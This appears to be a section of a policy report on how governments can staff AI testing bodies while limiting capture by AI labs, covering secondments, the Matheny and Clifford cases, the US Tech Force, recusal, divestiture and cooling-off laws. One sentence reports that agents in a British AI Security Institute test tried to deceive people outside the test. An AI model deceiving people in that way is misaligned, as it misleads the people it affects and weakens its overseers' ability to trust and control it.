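| Research partnerships | Lasting cooperation, often with universities | Regulators may come to need the partner's money or facilities | Germany's Fraunhofer institutes |

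Von Knebel recommends combining several methods so that regulators don't learn mainly from one group. Von Knebel also warns that temporary access to experts can make a regulator more dependent on outside expertise if its own staff learn nothing from it. Governments could balance industry's influence by paying public interest groups to prepare evidence, as Canada's energy regulator does.

Most of these examples come from finance, energy and other older industries, and the brief does not measure how much any regulator learned. All five methods can also involve the regulated companies. These methods can supplement a government's own experts, but officials must still be able to tell good submissions from bad ones.

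### Borrowed academics and the Matheny case

Academics are often the quickest experts to bring in. The US Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies temporarily borrow people from universities and nonprofits. *Governing by Assignment* (Cui, Ho and colleagues, 2024) found that these borrowed staff filled nearly one in eight full-time posts at the National Science Foundation in 2022. They remain employees of their home institution and may keep a salary well above government pay, but ethics laws treat them as federal employees for most purposes.

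Outside money is the main source of controversy. In December 2022 Politico reported that Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief, was helping to fund dozens of jobs in the Biden administration. Senator Chuck Grassley began a review of the practice weeks later. Cui and colleagues worry more about borrowed staff who lead agencies or hand out grants than about those who do basic research.

Jason Matheny's case shows how hard such arrangements are to judge. Matheny founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), he used the act to bring in Benjamin Buchanan, who ran a CSET project on AI and cybersecurity. Buchanan became a main architect of limits on advanced chip exports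 to China.

The newspaper traced a financial connection between CSET and Anthropic. Almost all of CSET's money came from the foundation Open Philanthropy, which gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Most of the foundation's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the chip limits.

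Senator Ted Cruz had complained about such hires in 2024, naming Moskovitz and claiming that large AI companies were influencing Biden's policy "from the inside". Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that both Biden and Trump had used the act to hire AI experts. The newspaper asked for Matheny's comment through RAND, the think tank he now runs, but printed no reply. Cruz's office did not respond to the newspaper's questions.

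The documents show a network of ties but no instruction from Moskovitz or Anthropic. Georgetown paid Buchanan's salary, but the federal government reimbursed it every month, so the foundation was not paying for his White House work. Anthropic's letter came years after his appointment and shows only that the company agreed with the policy. The Examiner itself notes that donors often support people who already share their views. The chip limits also hurt Nvidia, a much larger company.

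A more modest criticism is more convincing. Matheny recruited for the White House from the centre he had founded, so he already knew his new colleague's outlook. That could narrow the range of advice even if neither man ever thought about Anthropic.

Foundations also pay for younger recruits. The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains fellows in technology policy and places them in government and think tanks for one or two years. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* notes that Horizon's first funder, Open Philanthropy, was also an early backer of OpenAI. Horizon has placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices, six in Democratic ones, and others in the White House and the Defense and Commerce departments, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.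 Horizon says it does not pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for ideology. Even so, a foundation that worries mainly about catastrophe may attract applicants who share that concern.

Academics who stay at their universities may still depend on AI companies. The companies offer researchers free credits for using their models, and a researcher who needs next year's credits has a reason to avoid findings that would embarrass the company. A government that turns to professors instead of former AI company employees should ask who funds the professors' research.

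### Intelligence and national-laboratory staff

Security agencies and national laboratories employ people who know which instructions for making a weapon would work, and many already have security clearance. That makes them useful for judging a model's answers about nuclear material or cyberattacks, but they are less likely to know why a filter failed or how a company could retrain it.

Security clearance requirements also keep experts out. Peter Wallich, a former adviser at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), told GovInsider that long, restrictive vetting can stop experts who haven't lived in Britain for long from sharing what they know in classified settings. A body that recruits mostly from intelligence agencies may therefore have excellent security staff who cannot discuss their results with the best AI researchers.

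The United States gave its intelligence agencies a larger role in 2026. The June order on classified tests led to the pause in the US center's public reports, and this secrecy has been the clearest result of the approach so far. In October the White House put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a task force on AI's risks and opportunities. The task force has 120 days to report (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*), so its findings are probably not due until early 2027.

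### How the US nuclear regulator trains its own specialists

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civilian reactors in the United States, recruits graduates and teaches them to regulate. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About the Nuclear Regulator Apprenticeship Network Program* describes an 18-month course. Recruits spend 10 to 15 weeks on the basics of reactors and regulation, then work in at least three different offices for four to five months each. The programme is small, with 23 recruits in 2020 and 25 more in 2022.

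The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Qualification Program for Reactor Inspectors* (2025) gives inspectors 24 months to qualify fully, though they can do limited inspections under close supervision well before that. Inspectors who will be based at a power plant learn from a mentor, who checks each task against a written standard. At the end, they must perform important tasks under pressure in a simulation.

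Several things have helped the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) train its own inspectors. Reactors change slowly, and American companies have completed only three new ones in 25 years, so a mentor's experience stays useful. The NRC could list the tasks an inspector must perform because inspectors had performed them for decades. It also has legal access to the plants, a training centre in Tennessee and a career path that gives graduates a reason to stay. Industry pays for much of this through regulatory fees, which gives the NRC steady funding but also gives companies an argument for cutting it.

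AI testing has few of these advantages. By February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling in under five months. At that pace, that length would grow about twelvefold during an 18-month course, and lessons about a particular model would be out of date before the trainee finished.

Other skills would stay useful for longer. A trainee could learn how to design an experiment, keep reliable records, work out whether a result is due to chance and recognise an evasive answer. She could start helping with real tests after three or four months, as new inspectors do, and learn about current models from that work. The NRC retrains operations inspectors who move to a plant with a different design, but an AI testing body would need to retrain everyone several times a year.

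The two fields are also starting to overlap. For its 2027 intake, the NRC accepts graduates in computer science, cybersecurity and data science if they have also taken some engineering or physical science. Britain's institute has trained more than 400 civil servants in the basics of frontier AI, according to GovInsider. That should help officials in other departments understand the institute's findings, but a short course doesn't prepare them to test AI models themselves.

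### What the 2025 cuts did to technical staff

Governments can also quickly lose AI experts who have no ties to a lab. The Biden administration planned to bring in about 750 people with AI-related skills by September 2025. Listings for jobs requiring AI skills rose from 184 in 2021 to 318 in 2024, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Many recruits were therefore still on probation, and easier to dismiss than established staff, when the Trump administration began its mass dismissals in February 2025.

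The cuts and resignations shrank the federal workforce by roughly 250,000. According to Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026), they also eliminated 18F, a team that built digital services for other agencies. Nobody knows how many of the new AI staff left. From the start of 2025 to April 2026, agencies advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. The administration has since set up the US Tech Force, which recruits technologists for two-year terms, but Brookings argues that these short appointments cannot replace permanent staff.

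Most of these people helped agencies use AI rather than testing frontier models. The cuts are therefore weak evidence about the US center, but they make ordinary government careers look riskier to graduates choosing between an agency and a company.

The NRC lost many employees even though it had a training system. At the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *Hearing to Examine NRC's Proposed FY 2027 Budget* (2026), Commissioner Bradley Crowell said that it had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59. It lost more than ten times as many people as were in its first two graduate cohorts combined. ProPublica found that the losses were especially heavy among people with at least ten years' experience, who are the most likely to be mentors.

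Two other commissioners were more optimistic. Douglas Weaver told senators that the NRC was hiring about 80 people and changing how it worked so that staff could concentrate on what mattered most for safety. The chairman, Ho Nieh, said the agency wanted to do "less with less" by dropping work that contributed little.

The Energy Department, another source of scientists for AI testing, has also lost technical staff. According to the GAO, Congress's auditor, 409 people left the department's nuclear cleanup office in fiscal year 2025, 180 of them from occupations the office considers critical. A department that can't fill its own engineering posts is unlikely to lend many people to an AI testing body.

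Training its own experts doesn't guarantee a government independent regulators either, because it can train inspectors for decades and then order them to go easier on industry. ProPublica reports that Seth Cohen, a lawyer who had just joined the Energy Department, told people at a 2025 meeting to assume the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) would do "whatever we tell the NRC to do".

### Contracts with independent evaluators

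Contracts give a government access to whole teams that it could not easily hire. In the European AI Office's tender, the part covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks was worth €1.8 million and the part on cyberattacks €2 million, according to *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*. Over three years, €1.8 million is €600,000 a year for a consortium of at least six organisations, which is less than a single senior researcher at a frontier lab can earn.

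FAR.AI's consortium will give the Office threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models. SecureBio announced the award in February 2026, and the Commission has not yet announced a formal evaluation that uses this work, so it is too early to judge the results.

Outside evaluators need AI companies' cooperation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* points out that the companies largely decide what outsiders test, who pays them and what they publish. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. This could solve the access problem, but evaluators who work with a company's staff every day may come to share their outlook.

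People and money also move between evaluators and labs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts in the field own shares in frontier AI companies, and recommends that lead auditors own none in the company they examine. If a government hires an outside evaluator instead of a former lab employee, the evaluator's best tester may still have worked at the same lab.

New laws might reduce dependence on companies' goodwill. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. California will certify independent evaluators but does not require companies to use them. Mandatory audits give evaluators steady work, though evaluators will still have a reason to please companies if the companies can choose their auditors.

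### Expert panels

Expert panels suit questions that need broad judgment and little secret information. They meet too rarely to run tests themselves, but they can review a test plan or warn that a testing body is neglecting a risk, as the EU's scientific panel can do through formal alerts.

The membership of an expert panel matters because a panel can bring industry's influence into government even if no official has worked in industry. The EU's earlier expert group on AI ethics had 52 members, of whom only four were ethicists, according to von Knebel. Its guidelines won international praise, but the group dropped proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens. One participant complained of "extreme industrial weight".

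Organising experts also takes expertise. According to Stotles' *International Resource*, Britain paid the Canadian research institute Mila £720,000 to help deliver the 2025–26 International AI Safety Report. The contract was for an organisation that could find and recruit the necessary experts, so the government was partly paying for help in identifying them. Mila also published von Knebel's brief.

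### Public grants and computing

Grants can pay to develop new tests and to train people who may later join a testing body. Public computing lets researchers run experiments without asking a company for credits, at least on open-weight models, but it can't give them access to a lab's unreleased model.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examined who controlled the money, computers and model access in 12 African AI evaluation projects. Researchers who designed a test but did not control these resources were at most partially independent. By this measure, a grant gives researchers more independence than credits from a company, because the company can withdraw the credits at any time.

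The same study covers joint tests by national AI safety institutes. In a 2025 test of AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks about fraud and impersonation and translated material into Kiswahili. But Singapore and Britain led the work, and there is no record of the Kenyans running the models themselves. Kenya gained experience and credit as a co-author. It is unknown whether Kenya could repeat the test alone.

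### Can AI tools replace lab experience?

AI can already do part of a tester's job, as it did when the US center looked for flaws in ChatGPT Agent. A model can also write test software, try thousands of versions of an attack and search long records for odd behaviour. So a small team of good scientists can probably run many more tests than it could a few years ago.

It is less clear whether AI tools can replace lab alumni. They save the most work on tests that are already defined, which need the least lab experience. A model may suggest documents to request from a company, but it has no information about recent experiments the company left out of its report. No one seems to have compared how teams with and without lab alumni perform using the same tools. The tools also need supervision, since agents in one of AISI's tests tried to deceive people outside the test.

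Government testers who use an AI company's model to test AI companies become dependent on that company in a new way. The company may be able to see what the testers are asking, change the model halfway through a study, or let it refuse requests about hacking. It might also learn which weakness in its product the testers have nearly found.

Access can also end for political reasons. In August 2026 a federal judge called the US government's measures against Anthropic "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). A week later, a Pentagon official said the company was still officially a supply chain risk, as FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reports. A testing team that had built all its software around Claude could have lost its main tool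 during such a dispute.

A testing body can protect itself by using models from at least two companies and running an open-weight model on its own computers. The open-weight model would keep sensitive work private, but its hacking ability would lag the best closed models by about four to seven months, so testers relying on it would be examining new models with an older tool.

### A possible staffing mix

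For a testing body with 100 technical staff, about the size of Britain's, a reasonable mix might be:

| Background | Staff | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and nonprofits | 35 | Designing tests, analysing results, reviewing safety reports |
| Security agencies and national laboratories | 20 | Hacking, biology, chemistry and nuclear risks |
| Graduates trained in-house | 20 | Running and repeating tests, keeping records |
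| Ordinary software companies | 10 | Computing, security and AI tools |
| Frontier labs, within the past two or three years | 15 | Requests for evidence and disputes about fixes |

These numbers are a judgment that no study has tested. A body with legal powers might want more former lab employees to help it defend its orders, while one that studies only open-weight models might need hardly any. Contractors and a panel could add specialists for particular risks.

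Keeping the inside knowledge of the 15 lab alumni current would be expensive. If that knowledge is useful for about two years, the body would have to recruit seven or eight new alumni each year. Some of the earlier recruits could stay and move to work that depends less on recent experience.

Recruits from AI companies would mainly decide what evidence to request, spot missing experiments and judge whether a fix is feasible. They would not need to choose which risks the government body studies or approve its final report. If the body recruited from several labs, it could also ask someone who had never worked for a company to check that company's claim that a fix was impossible.

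## Which rules keep the expertise and limit capture?

A former lab researcher in a testing body may own shares in her old company, have friends there and hope to go back. No single rule deals with all of this, because each safeguard works on one problem and misses others:

| Problem | Safeguard | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Shares kept in a lab | Divestiture | Friendships, habits of thought, later jobs |
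| Ties to a former employer | Recusal | Decisions that affect every lab at once |
| Hopes of a next employer | Cooling-off period | Officials willing to wait |
| The pull of a lab salary | Higher pay, longer terms | Most of the pay gap |
| Views shared with the labs | Mixed teams, outside review | Views that the reviewers hold too |
| Leniency that nobody sees | Publication duties | Experiments that nobody ran |
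| Dependence on companies' goodwill | Legal rights of access | Ignorance of what to ask for |

Ethics officers also need to understand the AI industry to apply these rules well. One expert told Wei and colleagues that the US government reviews conflicts of interest less rigorously in AI than in older industries, because its ethics offices don't know the industry or the kinds of jobs people do in it. If an ethics officer doesn't know what a safety researcher hired from an AI lab did there, the officer will struggle to decide which tests the researcher should stay out of.

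### Matt Clifford and the limits of recusal

Since 2022, Matt Clifford had chaired Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on ambitious research. He had also advised the previous prime minister on AI and devised the government's AI action plan, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*. In 2026 he took a full-time job at Anthropic, leading its work with governments outside North America, as The Stack reported. He planned to remain ARIA's chair.

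According to a letter to Parliament from the science minister, McDonald (2026), officials learned of Clifford's Anthropic job on July 31 and agreed in August on measures they thought would let him do both jobs. He would withdraw from decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and information from ARIA could not be used to help the company. The public heard about the job on September 2.

Two days later Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the arrangement a "clear conflict of interest" (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Clifford decided on September 6 to resign, ending a plan that officials had spent August preparing and that had been public for four days. He said he did not want his new role to distract from ARIA's work (Jones, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026).

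The government asked Clifford to stay until November 6 while it looked for a successor. For those two months it set five safeguards:

- He should withdraw from discussions and decisions that could influence the wider AI sector in ways that benefit Anthropic disproportionately.
- He should not let information he gained as chair help Anthropic, and ARIA should not share sensitive information about the company or the AI sector inappropriately.
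- ARIA and Anthropic should agree no partnerships, and he should stay out of any discussion of possible ones.
- He should not use the post, or appear to use it, to support Anthropic's interests, fundraising or public profile.
- He should consider whether Anthropic's public positions conflict with his duties as chair, and raise any concerns early.

ARIA had to report to the department every two weeks on any use of these measures.

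Recusal was hard because, as Onwurah pointed out, much of ARIA's research involves AI. A chair with ties to one drug company can leave the room when that company applies for a grant, but ARIA's decisions can affect Anthropic even when it hasn't applied for anything. A decision on whether to fund cheaper AI chips or a new way to test models, for example, could help or hurt it. The chair can't really lead the agency if he stays out of all such decisions, and whenever he takes part, he has to judge whether the benefit to his employer is "disproportionate". The safeguards left much of that judgment to Clifford.

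The ban on partnerships is much easier to enforce, because anyone can see whether ARIA has signed one, while nobody can easily check whether Clifford used something he learned at ARIA when talking to people at Anthropic. Onwurah had also asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal. McDonald did not specify that limit in his letter, though he ordered a review of how his department handles conflicts.

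ARIA does not test AI models, and the letters describe no decision that favoured Anthropic. The case is still a warning for testing bodies, because officials knew about the conflict for a month and thought recusal would be enough. The timing suggests that public criticism did more than the August measures to end the arrangement.

### Recusal when there are only a few labs

Under the ordinary American rule, officials may not take part in a matter that would have a direct and predictable effect on their own finances or those of a company with which they are negotiating a job. Breaking the rule is a crime, according to the Department of Energy's *Ethics for Prospective DOE Employees*.

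The rule is much less strict before an official starts seeking a job. The Department of Commerce (2026), which runs the US testing center, tells its staff that sending a company a résumé counts as seeking a job, but asking for an application form does not. An official could therefore spend three years hoping that a lab will hire her before she has to recuse herself, even though that hope might influence her work.

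Under the same guidance, an official also takes part in a matter when she directs subordinates who are working on it. If a head of testing came from OpenAI and had to recuse herself from work on its models, she could not hand that work to her deputy and keep supervising it.

When there are only a few labs, each recusal removes a large share of the work a tester can do. Suppose a body tests five labs equally often. A tester who used to work at one of them can still test the other four. If she is also negotiating a job with a second, she can test three. If she also owns shares in a third, she arguably should not test any, because a damaging finding about another lab may raise the value of her shares.

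Recusal also keeps former lab employees off the tests they know most about. A testing body could keep some of that knowledge by letting a former Anthropic researcher answer colleagues' questions about which records the company keeps, while those colleagues plan the test, check her answers against the documents, and write the findings. She might still steer them away from something, but under a complete ban they would learn nothing from her.

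### Shares that are hard to sell

Divestiture is simple for an engineer from Microsoft, who can sell her shares in a day, but harder for someone from a lab whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange. The National Academies described this problem for scientists and engineers who take senior government posts. Small technology companies often pay them partly in shares that have no ready buyers, and much of the shares' value depends on growth that may come years later. They may also have unvested options, which they do not fully own yet and cannot sell.

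Suppose a researcher has shares in an AI lab worth $4 million on paper, half of them vested. If she resigns to join a testing body, she will typically lose the unvested half, and she may be able to sell the rest only when the lab arranges or permits a sale. Until then, the lab she is supposed to examine controls when she can cash out $2 million, which gives her a reason to stay on good terms with it. Putting the shares in a trust would not help much, because she would still know what was in it.

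The testing body could ask her to sell before she starts, but her next chance to sell may be months away. It could instead let her start at once on work that affects no particular lab, such as statistics or the security of the body's own computers, and move her to testing after the sale. That seems better than losing her or ignoring the shares. The problem will shrink if Anthropic and OpenAI complete the public share sales they were preparing in September 2026, though early shareholders often have to wait months after a listing to sell.

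### The US Tech Force

The US government took a different approach with its Tech Force, announced in December 2025. Most members are early-career technologists on two-year terms. Technology companies also supply managers, who take unpaid leave from their jobs and may keep their shares. The partners include OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Nvidia. The programme is designed for people to return to industry. CREW's *Request for investigation of OPM Director Scott Kupor’s financial conflicts of interest* (2026), a complaint by a Washington ethics watchdog, quotes a statement on the programme's website that companies are "committing to consider Tech Force alumni for employment".

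US law forbids outside pay for government work, so the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs the programme, asked the Justice Department whether members' shares could keep vesting. OPM's director, Kupor (2026), wrote in *Pounding the Rock at OPM* that nearly everyone OPM wanted to recruit from companies would have such deferred pay, and that making them forfeit it would be "unworkable".

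The Justice Department agreed in *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026), reasoning that shares awarded before government service reward earlier work, provided that the company treats people on other kinds of leave the same way. It advised companies to make any discretionary awards before nominating employees, so that nobody gets extra shares for joining the government.

However, the opinion depends on assumptions that may not hold. OPM asked the department to assume that members would recuse themselves from any matter affecting their company, so the opinion does not examine whether they could. OPM also described the typical recruit as young and relatively inexperienced, working on separate technical projects and not making policy. Yet an OPM spokesperson said the opinion would probably apply mainly to the 100 or more managers from companies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way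 for government to hire technologists* (2026). The opinion is also based on a large, publicly traded company and expressly excludes start-ups, so it gives little guidance on OpenAI, which was not publicly traded at the time.

Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, doubted that recusal would be easy for people who advise the government on AI while holding AI shares. He said the Bush administration would have refused such an arrangement. But Kupor said, "I think we can deal with the ethics issues," according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump’s Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that he also promised guardrails, including limits on the positions that people from companies could hold.

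An older Pentagon exchange programme offers an example of stricter rules. According to the Partnership for Public Service's *Trading Places* (2021), participants from companies must disclose their finances and may not see non-public information of business value. They may not supervise Pentagon employees or do work reserved for government unless the secretary requests it. The Tech Force, by contrast, recruits company staff specifically as managers.

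Kupor, who heads OPM, promoted the trading company Robinhood as a Tech Force partner while he owned shares in it. In June 2026 he reported selling Robinhood shares worth between $1.7 million and $3.5 million. OPM said his ethics review had not required him to sell because the agency had no financial relationship with the company. CREW has filed a complaint about this conflict of interest and asked the agency's inspector general to investigate.

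The Tech Force mainly helps agencies use AI, so its conflicts of interest are most likely to involve government purchases. A testing body that copied it would face more serious conflicts, because an engineer on leave from OpenAI could be judging models from OpenAI or its rivals. She would have less reason than other testers to seek a job offer, since she already has a job to return to. But she would still own shares in the company, have friends there and depend on it for her next promotion.

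Generous rules have not filled the programme quickly either. It had about 500 engineers in November 2026, half its first target, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Officials blamed slow onboarding and the federal hiring preference for veterans. Faster hiring might therefore add more technical staff than weaker ethics rules would.

### Do cooling-off laws work?

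The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the "Revolving Door" in Cabinet Departments* explains that most American cooling-off rules mainly restrict former officials from trying to influence the people they used to work with. These rules do not stop anyone from taking a job.

Even these limited rules reduce some moves into lobbying. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) compares American states that had adopted such laws for legislators with states that had not yet adopted them or never did. The laws cut the share of former legislators who registered as lobbyists within a year of leaving office from 6.1 percent to about 2.2 percent. Within two years, the share fell from 9.4 percent to about 4 percent.

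The laws also reduced the number of new candidates for office by about 15 percent, with a steeper decline among independents and moderates. The evidence was mixed on whether better-educated people stayed away. Sitting legislators became more likely to seek another term, which may be bad for elections, but a similar effect could help a testing body that keeps losing its staff. However, legislators are a weak comparison for AI experts, because few legislators could have earned a million dollars a year at a lab.

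Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, studied federal employees, who are a closer match. Senior officials may not contact their former agency on anyone's behalf for a year after leaving, but the rule applies only above a salary threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. Officials who care about later jobs therefore have a reason to stay just below it. They estimate that 49 percent of staff in 33 agencies did so, giving up about $6,400 in pay. Wirsching, in *Sorting for K Street*, found the same behaviour among congressional staff after a similar rule in 2007.

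The size of the effect is uncertain. In a draft from three months earlier, Kalmenovitz and colleagues had put the share at 31 percent and the sacrifice at $11,000. But in both drafts they found that people changed their careers to avoid a fairly mild restriction. The findings also suggest a problem with raising testers' pay. A tester whose pay rises above the threshold becomes subject to the restriction, so she may turn down a promotion to avoid it.

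Some evidence suggests that the rules change decisions as well as careers. The rise in SEC enforcement mentioned earlier occurred among lawyers paid above the threshold, after the one-year restriction began to cover SEC staff in 2014. *Search Frictions and Product Design in the Municipal Bond Market* (Brancaccio and Kang, 2022) uses differences between state rules on officials involved in issuing bonds, and finds that limits on those officials' later jobs led to simpler bonds. Fisman and colleagues consider this consistent with less influence by the banks that underwrite the bonds. It also fits the worry that officials may favour complex rules they can later sell advice on. A study of utility regulators, however, found that such laws had little effect on electricity prices.

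Lengthening a ban on contact may not achieve much. In *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023), Kalmenovitz and colleagues used their estimates to simulate different policies:

| Policy | Change in leniency | Change in people willing to work for government |
|---|---|---|
| No one-year restriction | +1.7% | +0.2% |
| Two-year restriction | −0.5% | −0.13% |
| Lenient officials twice as likely to be caught | −50% | −4.1% |

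Extending the ban to a second year does little to reduce leniency, partly because officials can avoid the rule by keeping their salaries below the level where it applies. Catching leniency more often reduces it far more, by about 12 percent for each percentage point of recruits lost, compared with about 4 percent for the longer ban. These figures come from a model, not from an agency that tried the policies. They measure leniency mainly by how light a burden an agency puts on companies, and a light burden is sometimes good policy.

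### The price of a two-year ban on lab jobs

A ban on working for a lab at all would be far more expensive than a ban on contacting old colleagues. Take the tester from the earlier example, who could earn $1 million a year at a lab and $250,000 elsewhere. A two-year ban would cost her

*2 × ($1,000,000 − $250,000) = $1.5 million*

If she thought when applying that she had a 30 percent chance of getting a lab job after government, the ban would reduce the expected value of the post by $450,000. People with the best prospects at labs would lose the most, and they are often the ones a testing body most wants to hire.

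The government could compensate former testers for the years when they can't work for a lab. But if seven testers left each year and it covered their full loss, this would cost $10.5 million, more than the US center's regular budget. The government could also limit the ban to companies whose models the tester had recently examined, but there are so few labs that this might still cover most of them.

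A narrower rule would let her join a lab at once but, for a year or two, keep her away from her former colleagues in government and from any dispute over models she had tested. This would protect the testing body from the influence of her friendships. Because she could still collect the lab salary, the rule would place little burden on recruits, but it would also do little to reduce the appeal of the lab job, so it would only partly satisfy critics.

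Even a full ban would weaken the incentive less than it seems to, because someone who expects to spend ten years at a lab can wait two years to join. The ban would matter more if the lab had lost interest in hiring them by then, which is plausible because technical knowledge goes out of date so fast. But it would then also punish testers whose skill had impressed the lab.

### Rules that work inside the testing body

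Higher pay helps to fill posts but, as calculated earlier, barely makes a lab job less attractive. Longer terms may do more to limit capture. American broadcasting commissioners who later joined the industry voted more in its favour in their final year. If testers behaved the same way, they would favour labs more during half of a two-year term but only a fifth of a five-year one. But knowledge brought from a lab may be out of date well before five years are up, so longer terms suit people hired for their judgment or research skill better than people hired for recent inside knowledge.

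Shared views are the hardest to regulate. Many of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought targeted measures against cultural capture would largely fail. The remedies Wei and colleagues list are hiring people from varied backgrounds, changing an agency's culture and teaching officials how this kind of influence works. A testing body could apply the first routinely by having staff who have never worked at a lab write their list of tests before they see the one lab alumni propose. The team would then have to give a reason for every test it dropped. This would take perhaps a day per model and deter almost nobody from applying to work there. Outside reviewers could check the reasons, though reviewers who trained at the same labs might find them all convincing.

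Making leniency easier to catch was the policy that performed best in the simulation, and publication duties and audits would do this. A testing body would publish the totals described earlier and show an auditor its drafts and its correspondence with companies. The simulation suggests this might deter some applicants, but they would include people who had hoped to profit from being lenient, and the government would lose little by missing those people.

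Legal rights of access to AI models make government less dependent on companies' goodwill, which personnel rules cannot do, and they don't make experts harder to recruit. However, they would probably not have settled the 2026 dispute over Britain's access to American models.

### Ranking the safeguards

The best-studied safeguard is not necessarily the one to adopt first, because the evidence on cooling-off periods comes from mild rules in other fields. The table starts with the strongest evidence:

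| Safeguard | Evidence that it limits capture | Cost to recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling-off period | Fairly strong: fewer moves into lobbying, more SEC enforcement | Low for a ban on contact, very high for a two-year ban on lab jobs |
| Audits and publication duties | Moderate: a large effect, but in a simulation | Moderate |
| Divestiture | Removes the financial interest by definition, though its effect on decisions is unmeasured | Low for listed shares, high for unlisted ones |
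| Mixed teams and outside review | Indirect: a strong professional identity made Dutch financial supervisors less lenient | Very low |
| Legal rights of access | Only a few months of European experience | None |
| Recusal | Weak: long-standing practice, but officials misjudged it in the Clifford case | Low, though the body loses advice where it is most useful |
| Higher pay and longer terms | Weak: higher pay closes little of the gap with labs | Higher pay attracts applicants, longer terms may deter some |

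On this evidence, a testing body should start with audits, mixed teams and a ban on contacting former colleagues. It should require staff to sell shares in any lab before they test models, with extra time for shares that are hard to sell. Recusal from a former employer's models is also worthwhile if the person can still answer questions. A long ban on lab jobs is the hardest measure to justify for ordinary testers, but it makes more sense for the few leaders who negotiate agreements with companies or decide what the public sees.

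Supporters and critics of industry hiring disagree most about whether people should cut ties with their companies before they start. Kupor thinks that good people will not come if they have to give up their shares. Cynthia Brown, CREW's senior ethics counsel, told Nextgov/FCW that people the government recruits from companies should leave those jobs first. Both could be right, since requiring a clean break might make a government body more independent but leave it with fewer experts. Supporters will accept some risk of leniency to avoid losing a researcher who could find what others miss. Critics reply that the public cannot rely on her findings if she is still waiting for a company's shares to vest.

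They also disagree about who would stay away. Supporters think it would be the most talented applicants, while critics think it would be those who see government as a route to a better job at a lab. The studies of legislators and federal staff cannot settle this for AI researchers, who can earn much more outside government. Testing bodies could help by asking everyone who turns down an offer whether the reason was the salary, the delay, the rules on shares or the limits on later work, and publishing the totals.
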